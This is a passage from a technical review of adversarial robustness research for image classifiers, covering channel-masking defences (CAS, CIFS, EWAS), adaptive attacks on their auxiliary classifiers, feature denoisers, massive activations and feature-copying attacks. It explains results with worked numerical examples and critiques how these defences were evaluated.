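With $\alpha = 10$, the sigmoid maps clearly negative relevances to nearly 0 and clearly positive ones to nearly 1. The softplus (with $\alpha = 5$) and the softmax (with $T = 1$) also give larger multipliers to more relevant channels.

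A small example shows why the choice of classes matters. Suppose an attack on a picture of a dog leaves four channels with the values (1.6, 1, 0.5, 1.5). The weights for "dog" are (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1) and those for "cat" are (−1, 0.5, −0.5, 1). If the probe has the same weights as the last layer, the sigmoid gives these results:

| Classes behind the mask | Mask | "Dog" logit | "Cat" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
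| No mask | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dog | (1, 0.99, 0.01, 0) | 2.09 | −1.10 |
| Cat | (0, 0.99, 0.01, 1) | −1.00 | 1.99 |
| Dog and cat | (0.5, 1, 0, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.45 |

When two classes score closely, a mask for one class pushes the network clearly toward the class the probe predicted. If an attacker makes the probe predict "cat", the mask makes the network predict "cat" too, although it would have predicted "dog" without a mask. A mask for both classes halves the strength of the channels that distinguish them, and the rest of the network determines the prediction.

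The experiments fit this reasoning. With masks for the top class only, accuracy was 47.24% whether the attacker targeted the probes alone or chose the best mixture of targets, so fooling the probes was enough to fool the network. With masks for the top two classes, an attack on the probes left them correct on 48.72% of images and the full network correct on 54.96%, so the later layers recovered from some of the probes' mistakes.

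The loss combines the final and the probe predictions much as in CAS:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\ell_{\text{final}} + \frac{\beta}{(1+\beta)\,|I|}\sum_{l\in I}\ell_{\text{probe},l},$$

where $I$ is the set of layers with probes and $\beta = 2$. Under PGD-20, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 46.64% without CIFS, 49.87% with the sigmoid mask, 50.38% with softplus and 51.23% with softmax. The softmax mask also raised the accuracy for cats from 16.7% to 22.3%. On these figures, suppressing negatively relevant channels gives a little over three points, and ranking the rest by relevance gives up to 1.4 more.

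### What happens when the attacker aims at the auxiliary classifier

A network with CAS or CIFS makes several predictions, and an attacker can try to spoil any of them. Bai and colleagues attacked the same weighted sum of losses that they had used in training. Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose the weight $\beta$, including the extreme of ignoring the final prediction altogether, and reported the lowest accuracy. They placed both kinds of module in two layers of a ResNet-18 and obtained these accuracies under PGD-20:

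| Target of the attack | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Final prediction only ($\beta = 0$) | 88.45% | 52.64% |
| Both, $\beta = 2$ | 49.76% | 51.23% |
| Both, $\beta = 100$ | 47.04% | 51.41% |
| Auxiliary prediction in the earlier layer only | 45.29% | 54.96% |

The plain adversarially trained network had 46.62% accuracy. With a training weight of 2, CAS therefore seems to add about three points, but against the most effective choice of attack target it is more than a point less accurate than the plain network. Under PGD with 100 steps, the lowest accuracies were 44.72% for the plain network, 43.22% for CAS and 48.70% for CIFS.

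The 88.45% in the first row is higher than the CAS network's 86.73% accuracy on clean images. An attack that improves accuracy is following misleading gradients. These may come from the design of CAS, in which the auxiliary prediction selects the column of $M$ that multiplies the channels. That choice jumps from one class to another, so it has no useful gradient. In training, the column always belongs to the true class, so later layers can learn to infer the label from how the channels are scaled. The gradient of the final loss therefore doesn't show an attacker that changing the column would change the answer.

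This also casts doubt on the experiment in which Bai and colleagues removed the multiplication. Accuracy under attack was lower without it, but removing it also removed an obstacle for the attacker. When they attacked the auxiliary classifier alone, they still measured 47.99% accuracy, against 46.50% for the plain network. That test used their own training runs, so the two papers disagree about whether CAS gives a small gain or a small loss. Either way, much of the larger advantage in their other tests is doubtful, including an apparent rise in accuracy from 45.05% to 83.32% under one black-box attack.

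AutoAttack gives smaller differences. Bai and colleagues reported that CAS raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 41.90% to 44.74% at the end of training, and from 46.58% to 47.40% at the best point during training. Yan and colleagues reported in their appendix 44.00% for the plain network, 42.70% for CAS and 46.20% for CIFS. They used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, a self-adjusting PGD and the gradient-free Square Attack, on 2,000 images. Each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 1.1 points, although testing all three networks on the same images makes the differences somewhat more certain. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the accuracies were 40.60%, 39.30% and 42.10%, in the same order.

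CIFS holds up better than CAS when the attacker can choose the target, but its gain depends on when training stops. Adversarially trained networks often become less robust late in training as they overfit to the training images. Under 100-step PGD, the plain ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 49.47% at its best to 44.72% at the end of training. With CIFS, accuracy peaked at 49.76% and then fell by only about a point. In the larger WRN-28-10, the plain network's best was 54.17%, compared with 52.03% for CIFS. Stopping a plain network's training early could therefore provide most of the benefit of CIFS. The effect of CIFS also depends on the kind of adversarial training. Combined with TRADES, it lowered accuracy from 48.83% to 43.65%.

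### Scaling each element separately

A channel can hold useful activity in one place and misleading activity in another, and multiplying the whole channel by one number scales both equally. *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022) proposes EWAS, which gives every element its own multiplier. As in CAS, the multipliers are the weights of an auxiliary linear classifier, but this classifier takes the whole feature map as input instead of the channel averages. The 2023 journal version supports this approach by observing that attacks change only some of the elements in an activation.

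The reported gains from EWAS are far larger than those from CAS or CIFS. Under PGD-20, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 64.84% accuracy with EWAS, compared with 44.33% for the plain network, 50.55% for a new run of CAS and 49.49% for a new run of CIFS. Under the C&W (Carlini and Wagner) attack, which works on the margin between logits, EWAS reached 82.35%, two points below its accuracy on clean images.

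An appendix to the 2022 paper undercuts these results. It varies the weight $\lambda$ that the attacker gives to the auxiliary loss, which was 0.01 in training and in the main tests:

| Attacker's $\lambda$ | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.33% | 84.60% |
| 0.01 | 64.84% | 82.35% |
| 0.1 | 56.22% | 60.91% |
| 0.5 | 47.55% | 47.90% |
| 10 | 46.66% | 46.79% |
| Plain network | 44.33% | 44.70% |

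When the attacker gives the auxiliary classifier enough weight, the gain under PGD-20 shrinks from 20.5 points to 2.3. In a wider network, it shrinks to about 0.1. With $\lambda = 0$, accuracy is again higher on attacked images (84.73%) than on clean ones. EWAS's robust accuracy is at most 46.66%, the lowest figure.

The same paper is one of the few later re-tests of CAS. It reports accuracy under AutoAttack of 39.35% for the plain network, 65.31% for CAS and 63.22% for EWAS, but these figures are hard to believe. The test used one gradient-based attack and Square Attack, and CAS was almost 15 points more accurate under it than under PGD-20, so it evidently missed adversarial examples that the simpler attack found. Bai and colleagues' own AutoAttack figure for CAS was about 20 points lower.

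Clean and attacked images produced less similar responses in the last hidden layer of the EWAS network than in the same layer of a plain adversarially trained network. This would count against the feature-pattern hypothesis if EWAS were as robust as the main tests suggest, but most of its robustness disappears under a better attack. The observation is therefore weak evidence about whether a robust network needs similar patterns for both kinds of image.

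Work after EWAS has continued to criticize suppression for discarding information. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), later work argued that non-robust features still contain useful cues, and replaced suppression with modules that separate these features out and adjust them. Other methods clean up feature maps by position instead of by channel.

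### Do the masks show what causes the error?

CAS, CIFS and EWAS all train the mask and the network together, so networks trained with and without a mask differ in all their weights. With the softmax mask, for example, most channels in the last hidden layer of the CIFS network became nearly irrelevant to the class and usually inactive, and the network relied mainly on the few that remained. Yan and colleagues suggest that removing redundant channels in this way reduces overfitting and perhaps the network's capacity. That would explain the smaller decline late in training even if negatively relevant channels play no special role. They also concede that they can explain only intuitively why adjusting channels improves robustness.

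Changing the channels of a fixed network, as Coppola and Lee did, gives better evidence of cause. But turning down the channels that lower the true class's logit would not be enough, because in the last hidden layer this always raises that logit, whether or not the attack changed those channels. A fair test would require choosing the channels without using the label, or comparing the result with that of an equally strong mask on other channels. Training networks with random masks would also help, since the Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint already includes random channel selection.

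### Massive activations

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) intervened on fixed networks in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. Massive activations are a handful of values in a hidden layer that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first described them in transformer language models, which split their input into pieces called tokens and pass information between them. Vision transformers treat patches of an image as tokens. Fahradyan and colleagues also found massive activations in vision transformers, a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network, and observed that these activations grow during training at about the time accuracy under attack rises.

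In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, they set the four largest activations to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing four random ones. Since zeroing also affects clean images, they measured how many predictions stayed the same under attack, whether right or wrong:

| Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy | Predictions unchanged by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.88% | 39.84% |
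| Largest four | 59.38% | 21.88% |
| Random four | 71.72% | 38.75% |

Their explanation depends on how far a unit's input is from the boundary where its output switches between zero and a positive value. For an input $x$, weights $w$ and bias $b$, that distance is $|w^\top x + b| / \|w\|$. With weights of (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of −1, the input (1, 1) is 0.4 from the boundary, and raising the second value to 10 increases the distance to 7.6. A massive activation can therefore move the inputs of many units away from their boundaries, so small changes to the image leave the network in a region where it behaves linearly. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that this happens when the activation is large enough and the weights on it don't cancel its effect, but only for a fully connected network with shortcuts and no attention or normalisation. Linear behaviour also doesn't make a network robust, as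 the attack on the linear classifier with 3,072 weights showed.

The comparison with random activations is also uneven. Zeroing a massive activation removes far more from the layer than zeroing an ordinary one, and clean accuracy fell by 12.5 points. Earlier work on language models, cited by Fahradyan and colleagues, found that zeroing massive activations harms a model badly but replacing them with their average values makes almost no difference. Doing the same replacement in the vision transformer would help separate the effect of removing a constant from the effect of removing a response to the image. The evidence also comes from very weak attacks. In the experiments that tracked the ResNet-18 and the vision transformers through training, the budget was 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1. As an ℓ∞ budget, that is less than one brightness level and about a twelfth of the usual 8/255.

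Massive activations differ from the larger activations that Bai and colleagues found under attack. They are a few values that develop over training, whereas Bai and colleagues compared clean and attacked images in one network and averaged activations across hundreds of channels. Massive activations can still resemble a class pattern. In the fully connected network, which classified handwritten digits, images of the same digit had their large activations in the same positions, and those positions differed between digits. However, the published figure covers only three digits, with seven images each.

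The z-score used by Hu and colleagues would work badly on such a layer. Suppose one of 64 channels has a value of 1,000 and the others are close to 1. The standard deviation is then about 124, so a difference of 1 between two ordinary channels shrinks to 0.008 in the feature pattern. An attack could rearrange the values of the ordinary channels almost completely and barely change the pattern.

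## Do attacks disturb where features appear in the image, and does correcting that help?

The feature pattern of Hu and colleagues and the channel masks of CAS and CIFS do not depend on where in the image a channel responds. Other researchers have compared clean and attacked images position by position and built defences that clean up either the image or the network's feature maps.

### Activity in the background

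Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, compared how single channels in the middle of a normally trained ResNet-50 responded to clean and attacked ImageNet photographs. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The channels responded mainly to informative parts of the clean photographs, but in the attacked ones they also responded across regions with no relevant content. In one example, the network classified a digital clock as a "space heater" after the attack. Xie and colleagues call the extra activity feature noise and propose that it overwhelms the response to the real object.

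Their evidence is a set of example pictures. They say that feature noise is hard to measure because changing a network's design or training tends to change the size of all its features. The examples don't include photographs with random noise as strong as the attacks, so they can't show how much of the background activity is specific to attacks.

### Class activation maps

A class activation map shows how much each position in the last feature map adds to a class's logit. At each position, one multiplies every channel's value by that channel's weight for the class and adds up the products:

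$$M_k(h,w) = \sum_d W_{kd}\, f_{d,h,w}, \qquad z_k = b_k + \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} M_k(h,w).$$

The second equation holds for networks that average the last feature map over positions and then apply one linear layer.

Suppose the last feature map has two channels of 2 by 2 positions, with weights of 1 and −1 for "dog". The first channel has a 4 in the top left corner, where the dog is, and the second has a 2 in the bottom right. All other values are 0. The map for "dog" is then 4 in the top left, −2 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, and its average is 0.5. If an attack adds 1 to the second channel in the two remaining corners, the map falls to −1 there and its average falls to 0. The response at the dog's position is still 4, but the negative values in the background now cancel it.

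The same equation limits what we can conclude from these maps. An attack that lowers the logit for "dog" must lower the average of the map for "dog", so some change in the map is expected and only the locations of the changes are informative. Since the logits depend only on averages over the last feature map, misplaced features can cause an error only in earlier layers.

### Promotion and suppression

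Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, studied what an attack's changes to each part of an image do. They attacked ImageNet photographs, mostly towards a chosen wrong class (the target), divided each photograph into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, and removed the attack's changes from one square at a time. If the true class's logit rose, the changes in that square had been suppressing the true class, and if the target's logit fell, they had been promoting the target. Xu and colleagues called a square promotion-dominated if the fall in the target's logit was more than twice the rise in the true class's, suppression-dominated if it was less than half the rise, and balanced otherwise.

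In their examples, the squares that suppressed the true class lay where the clean image's map for that class was highest, and the squares that promoted the target class lay where the attacked image's map for that class was highest. Where the two regions overlapped, the same changes did both.

They also calculated how much of the perturbation's ℓ2 length fell within the top 30% of a class activation map. A perturbation spread evenly over the image would score $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$, so even a score above one half may not show that the perturbation is concentrated in that region. Across 5,000 images, an iterative version of FGSM scored lowest of four attacks, and an attack designed to change only a few groups of pixels scored highest. The overlap between perturbations and important regions therefore depends partly on how the attack works. PGD under an ℓ∞ budget changes nearly every pixel,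 so the locations of its changes provide little evidence about which regions matter.

In another test, Xu and colleagues confined an attack to the region most important for the true class. To turn a "flatworm" into a "knot", the attack needed changes of up to 1.2 in a single square, compared with 0.25 when it could use the whole image. They concluded that suppressing the true class is not enough and that the attack must also promote the target elsewhere. That is plausible, but any attack limited to fewer pixels has to change them more. Confining the attack to a random region of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

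Finally, they looked at which channels the attacks disturbed, using a technique called network dissection. It uses images in which people have labelled every pixel with concepts such as colours, textures, parts and objects. For each channel, the technique enlarges the grid of activations to the size of the image and keeps the positions whose activations are in the channel's top 5%. It then scores their overlap with each concept as the area that both cover divided by the area that either covers. A channel that scores above 0.04 for a concept counts as a detector of it.

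Xu and colleagues measured how much these high-activity areas changed in a ResNet-152 under an untargeted PGD attack. The channels that changed most matched recognisable concepts better than randomly chosen channels did (p < 0.05 in most comparisons), and the link was stronger in deep layers. When an attack made the network classify a table lamp as a "studio couch", lamp detectors in the last block responded less and sofa detectors responded more. Likewise, when it classified an airliner as a "seashore", airplane detectors responded less and beach detectors responded more. At least in these examples, the extra activity has recognisable content and isn't just noise. The statistical test only compares how much channels change with how well they match concepts, so it doesn't show that these channels cause the wrong label.

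### Small errors grow from layer to layer

If attacks cause activity in the wrong places, an obvious remedy is to clean the image before the network sees it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained two denoisers to bring attacked ImageNet pictures as close as possible to the clean originals, pixel by pixel. One was an autoencoder, which compresses the picture and rebuilds it. The other was a U-net, which estimates the attacker's changes and subtracts them. With a budget of 16 levels, an Inception v3 network gave these results:

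| Denoiser | Remaining difference per pixel value | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% | 76.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360 | 36.7% | 58.3% |
| U-net | 0.0164 | 13.8% | 75.3% |

The U-net removed more than 60% of the pixel difference, but accuracy did not improve. The autoencoder left over twice as much difference as the U-net, yet it gave far higher accuracy on attacked images and much lower accuracy on clean ones. Pixel closeness is therefore a poor predictor of whether the network will give the right label.

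Liao and colleagues explain this by error amplification. They measure the relative change at layer $l$ as

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x') - f_l(x)\|_1}{\|f_l(x)\|_1},$$

where $f_l$ stands for the activations of that layer. What the denoiser leaves behind grows as it passes through the network, until it is large enough in the top layers to change the label. Growth of this kind compounds quickly. If each of 20 layers increased the relative change by 15%, a change of 1% in the image would reach about 16% at the end. Some growth is unavoidable whenever a tiny change to an image flips the label, but the U-net result shows how little of the attack has to survive.

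Their solution keeps the U-net and changes its goal. The denoised image $\hat{x}$ no longer has to resemble the original in its pixels, but has to produce similar activations in the classifier:

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1.$$

Liao and colleagues set $l$ to the last convolutional layer in one version and to the logits in another. They trained the denoiser on 210,000 attacked pictures and left the classifier's weights fixed, so the classifier had no adversarial training. The attacks in their tests did not take the denoiser into account. They call some of these attacks white-box, but acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the correct term.

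The method won a defence competition at NIPS 2017. Xie and colleagues later tested it against the five best attacks from that competition, with a budget of 32 levels, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified all five attacked versions correctly. Its accuracy was 0.04%, or 13.4% without the two most effective attacks.

### Removing noise from class activation features

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, also put a denoiser in front of a fixed classifier, but they trained it on a different kind of attack. Their class activation features are the terms of a class activation map before one adds them up. For the predicted class $c$, channel $d$ contributes $\phi_{d,h,w} = W_{cd}\,f_{d,h,w}$ at each position. With $\Phi(x)$ for all these values together, the attack looks for

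$$\max_{x'} \|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The attack needs no label, since it only pushes the altered image's features as far as possible from those of the clean image. It uses the same small signed steps as PGD. As published, it starts from the clean image, where the distance is zero and the gradient gives no direction, so a working version presumably adds a small random change first.

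The denoiser then learns to undo the damage using a loss with two parts. The first is the distance between the class activation features of the clean and repaired images. In the version that scored better, this part compares the feature maps and the class weights separately. The second comes from another network trained to distinguish repaired images from real ones, which helps the denoiser restore fine texture. Removing the first part weakened the defence much more than removing the second.

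When PGD attacked a VGG-19 classifier on CIFAR-10 without regard to the denoiser, the classifier with the denoiser labelled 87.2% of the images correctly. With the denoiser of Liao and colleagues, the figure was 53.1%. Zhou and colleagues then gave the attacker more information:

| PGD attack on VGG-19 with a denoiser | Liao and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker trains a similar denoiser and attacks that | 35.0% | 43.2% |
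| Attacker uses approximate gradients for the denoiser, 20 steps | 15.0% | 48.8% |
| Attacker uses the denoiser's exact gradients | 1.9% | 4.8% |

The denoiser gives almost no protection against an attacker who knows about it and uses its gradients, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. This may be because they generate every training attack against the classifier alone, never against the denoiser and classifier together. The denoiser therefore learns to repair images that fool an unprotected classifier, but an attacker can look for images that it repairs badly.

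Zhou and colleagues also found that stronger attacks moved the class activation features further and fooled the classifier more often. This is a correlation between two quantities that the weights of the last layer connect directly.

### Denoising blocks inside the network

The blocks of Xie and colleagues work on feature maps instead of pixels, and they train together with the rest of the network on attacked images. The best version uses non-local means, which replaces the channel values at each position with a weighted average over all positions. If $x_i$ is the list of channel values at position $i$, the result is

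$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j} w(x_i, x_j)\, x_j,$$

where $w$ is large for positions with similar content and $C(x)$ is a normalising factor. In the simplest variant, $w$ is the dot product of $x_i$ and $x_j$, and $C(x)$ is the number of positions.

For example, a map with two channels and four positions might have the values (3, 0) at three positions and, because of an attack, (0, 1) at the fourth. Dot-product weights turn (3, 0) into (20.25, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 0.25), so the stray activity falls from 1/3 of the activity at each other position to 1/81. But a small object that appears in only one position would shrink in the same way. The block therefore passes the result through a layer that mixes the channels at each position, and adds it back to the original map. When Xie and colleagues left out the mixing layer, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 45.5% to 36.8%. When they left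 out the original map, the network failed to train.

They trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with adversarial training, with and without four of these blocks, and tested it with a budget of 16 levels:

| ResNet-152 | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without blocks | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| With four blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The attacker knew the whole network and computed gradients through the blocks, so this gain is much more credible than the gains from the image denoisers. However, each attack had to make the network choose a specific wrong class, picked at random from the other 999. This is harder than causing any error, so accuracy against untargeted attacks would probably be lower in both rows.

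Most of the robustness came from adversarial training, and the denoising blocks added about three points. Xie and colleagues checked that this gain was not simply due to a larger network. Blocks with the mixing layer but no denoising helped less, as did four ordinary residual blocks. Even a plain average over 3 by 3 neighbouring positions did better than both of these alternatives under white-box attack, but under black-box attack such local filters were no better than blocks without denoising.

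It is less clear that the blocks work by removing noise that attacks create. Accuracy also rose by three points on clean images, which contain no such noise. Accuracy under a 2,000-step attack, as a share of clean accuracy, rose only from 63% to 65%. The blocks may mostly help an adversarially trained network classify better in general. They did not significantly change the clean accuracy of normally trained ResNet-152 networks, so the benefit seems to depend on adversarial training.

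*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports a small gain from feature denoising. In its comparison of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, feature denoising raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.11% to 44.57%.

### Separating features and repairing the bad ones

Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2023, adjusts non-robust features instead of suppressing them. An FSR module splits a feature map into activations it treats as robust and those it treats as non-robust. It keeps the first group and passes the second through a small additional network, which is meant to recover any remaining information about the class. The module and the classifier are trained together using adversarial training.

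Two later papers compared FSR with a plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, FSR raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 45.92% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.04% to 82.78%. Lao and colleagues measured a rise from 44.11% to 46.41% and a fall in clean accuracy from 85.02% to 81.46%. In both papers, the gain on attacked images was modest and the loss on clean images was larger. On CIFAR-100, the gain in the first paper was only 0.7 points. In the same paper, CAS and CIFS did worse than the plain network under AutoAttack on both datasets.

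These comparisons used standard attacks, none of them designed against the separation step. Lao and colleagues describe their own test of FSR as non-adaptive. CAS and EWAS lost most of their apparent gains once attackers targeted the modules' auxiliary classifiers, so FSR needs a similar test before one can trust even its gains in these comparisons. Another criticism, from the 2026 comparison, is that the repair networks are built much like the rest of the classifier, which makes it hard to tell what they contribute beyond extra parameters.

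### Averaging over shifted copies

Lao and colleagues' method requires no training. It makes copies of the image, each shifted by up to $d$ pixels horizontally and vertically (49 copies when $d = 3$), and runs every copy through the network up to a chosen layer. It then realigns the feature maps, averages them and passes the average through the remaining layers. The attacker's changes are tuned to one alignment of the image with the network's grid, so their effects should differ from copy to copy and partly cancel, while the response to the real object stays.

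If the effects on $N$ copies were uncorrelated, averaging would shrink them to $1/\sqrt{N}$ of their typical size, or 14% for 49 copies. If they are equally large and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the fraction that remains is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}}.$$

Lao and colleagues measured average correlations between 0.09 and 0.41 in the layers of a small vision transformer, under an attack that took the averaging into account. At those correlations, averaging 49 copies would leave between 33% and 65% of the effect, so the cancellation is much weaker than in the ideal case.

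They applied the method to a ResNet-18 that already had adversarial training, and tested it on CIFAR-10 against attackers who did and did not know about the averaging. The "worst of several" column counts an image as correct only if it withstands every attack in a set that includes FGSM, PGD and C&W:

| ResNet-18 | Clean | PGD-20 | Worst of several | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 85.02% | 48.22% | 45.90% | 44.11% |
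| With averaging, attacker unaware | 84.93% | 56.08% | 53.68% | 49.78% |
| With averaging, attacker aware | 84.93% | 53.58% | 50.95% | not reported |

A gain of about five points remains when the attacker computes gradients through every shifted copy, and clean accuracy hardly changes. No other method in this section does as well on CIFAR-10, though this one has not yet been tested against a defence-aware version of AutoAttack. Lao and colleagues consider it an advantage that such attacks take eight times as long and need 10.6 gigabytes of memory for one ImageNet-sized picture, but a determined attacker can meet both requirements.

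However, this gain is poor evidence about the positions of features. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the procedure averaged the shifted copies' feature maps after the last convolutional block, just before the network averages over positions. Apart from effects at the edges of the image, shifting those maps back therefore changes nothing, and the procedure amounts to averaging the logits of the shifted copies. The network becomes more robust because it combines several slightly different views, whether or not the attack moved any features.

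Position does matter when the averaging happens earlier in the network. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without adversarial training, accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255 was 8.5% with no defence. It rose to 16.9% with averaging after the first convolution, 24.9% after the second block and 21.8% after the third. Lao and colleagues suggest that features in the middle of the network are stable enough to line up after a shift but still close enough to the pixels for the attack's effects to cancel. They do not report how accurate these networks are against an attacker who knows about the averaging. The attack also seems to have been weak, since accuracy was 8.5% even without a defence, and this budget usually reduces it to almost zero in such networks.

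## Is the attacked pattern corrupted, or is it a valid pattern of another class?

An attack that makes a network classify a picture of a dog as a cat could fill the network's layers with activity that matches no object, or it could produce the activity of an ordinary cat picture. Denoising methods assume the first. But when an attack made a network classify a table lamp as a "studio couch", Xu and colleagues found that the network's sofa detectors responded more strongly, much as they might to a real sofa.

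The distance that Hu and colleagues use doesn't distinguish a corrupted pattern from a valid pattern of another class. Suppose that a layer has four channels, with the class pattern (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) for "dog" and (−1.41, 0, 1.41, 0) for "cat". One attack on a dog picture produces exactly the cat pattern, and another produces (0, 1.41, 0, −1.41), which matches neither class. Both results are 5.66 away from the dog pattern, but a filter that rejects abnormal activity could stop only the second attack. The channel counts of Bai and colleagues don't distinguish the two cases either, because a channel that dog pictures rarely activate may be one that cat pictures activate often.

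The attacker's goal also matters. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, which pulls the features towards that class, whereas an untargeted attack is not directed at any particular class.

### Copying another picture's features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, built an attack that ignores labels altogether. It starts from a source picture $I_s$, such as a car, and a guide picture $I_g$, such as a dog. It then looks for a picture that stays close to the car in its pixels but matches the dog inside the network:

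$$I_\alpha = \arg\min_I \|\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta,$$

where $\phi_k(I)$ stands for the activations of layer $k$. The budget $\delta$ was usually 10 brightness levels out of 255. Most of the experiments used Caffenet, an early ImageNet network, and matched the features of its last hidden layer, which has 4,096 units.

At that budget, the attack reduced the average distance to the guide to 12% of the original source-guide distance. Although the attack's objective contains no label, Caffenet classified 95 of 100 altered pictures as the guide's class and none as the source's. The other networks that Sabour and colleagues tried assigned the guide's class in 97 to 100% of cases.

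Pictures reconstructed from the activations of lower layers looked more like the source, and those from higher layers looked more like the guide. So even this attack, which directly targets internal features, leaves much of the source's pattern in place in the lower layers.

### Do the copied features look ordinary?

A feature vector can be close to that of a dog picture and still be unusual, for example if it differs in a direction in which the vectors of real dog pictures never vary. Sabour and colleagues checked for such irregularities in three ways.

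For each altered picture and for its guide, they first found the three training pictures of the guide's class with the closest features. In Caffenet, the two sets of three were identical for 71% of the pairs and shared at least two pictures for 95%. In the later network GoogLeNet, the figures were 87% and 100%.

Next, they fitted a Gaussian distribution, centred on the guide, to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours. This distribution describes the directions in which real pictures near the guide vary. The altered pictures fitted it well compared with real neighbours that were not used to fit it.

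Their last test compares directions. If $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the 15 reference neighbours and $z$ is the feature vector under test, the score is

$$\Omega(z, g) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\langle x_i - z,\; x_i - g\rangle}{\|x_i - z\|\,\|x_i - g\|},$$

the average cosine between the directions from $z$ and from the guide $g$ to the same neighbours. A point at the guide scores 1. A point far outside the group sees all the neighbours in roughly one direction and scores lower. The altered pictures again scored like real ones.

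All three tests partly measure how well the attack worked. A point very close to the guide will share its neighbours, fit a distribution centred on it and have similar directions to everything nearby. This hardly matters when the question is whether an attack can produce an ordinary pattern of the wrong class, which it clearly can in ImageNet networks.

This result may not depend on anything the network has learned about dogs. Sabour and colleagues repeated the attack on Caffenet with random, untrained weights. The distance to the guide in the last hidden layer again fell to 12% with one kind of random weights, and to 26% with another. An untrained network has learned nothing about dogs or cars, so the attack's success there must come from how such networks transform pictures in general.

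On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack sometimes worked, but in other cases it had to change the picture so much that traces of the guide became visible. One likely reason is that a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 input values, compared with 154,587 for Caffenet, so an attacker has far fewer small changes to add up. Much of the other evidence on feature patterns comes from CIFAR-10, where copying a pattern exactly may be harder.

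*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) extends the method to target any feature vector at any layer, even one that doesn't come from a real picture. An attacker could then target the average features of a wrong class, which is close to targeting that class's pattern.

### Attacks that aim only at the label

Most attacks don't try to copy a guide's features. Sabour and colleagues compared their altered pictures with ones from an older method that searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The features of the older method's pictures were not close to their nearest neighbours and fitted the distribution around those neighbours badly. These pictures also kept more of the source's activity. In the last hidden layer, 39% of the units active for either the source or the altered picture were active for both, compared with 12% when the attack copied a guide. In the fifth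 convolutional layer, the figures were 70% and 33%.

So a targeted attack can produce both a wrong label and an unusual pattern. This is probably in large part because the search for the smallest change stops just after the label flips, near the boundary between two classes, where there may be few real pictures.

PGD continues for a fixed number of steps and may push the features much further. Su and colleagues tracked the features in the last hidden layer of CIFAR-10 networks that had reached neural collapse. In such a network, the ten directions from the average of all features to the average of each class are as far apart as possible, with an angle of about 96 degrees (a cosine of −1/9) between every pair. A targeted PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 moved the features of training pictures almost exactly to the average of the target class.

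This is strong evidence that the final pattern can be an ordinary one for the wrong class, but part of the result follows from the geometry. In a collapsed network, the last layer's weights for "cat" point in the same direction as the arrow for "cat", so lowering the loss for "cat" moves the features in that direction almost by definition. The informative finding is that a change of 8/255 is enough to move them all the way to an ordinary "cat" pattern.

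Untargeted PGD destroys the clustering instead. Grouping pictures by their true class can produce this result even when no pattern is corrupted. Suppose an attack turns half the dog pictures into cats and the other half into horses. Every attacked picture could sit exactly at the average of a class, yet the "dog" group would be scattered, with its own average halfway between cat and horse. Su and colleagues ran the targeted attacks, with equal numbers for every class, to remove this effect. They describe attacked pictures as leaping from one cluster to another, with a slight deviation in angle.

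The angle matters more than the distance for Hu and colleagues' hypothesis, because the z-score discards scale. Su and colleagues measured a slightly different angle, since they subtracted an average over pictures instead of channels, but the two angles should usually agree when features land almost exactly on a class average.

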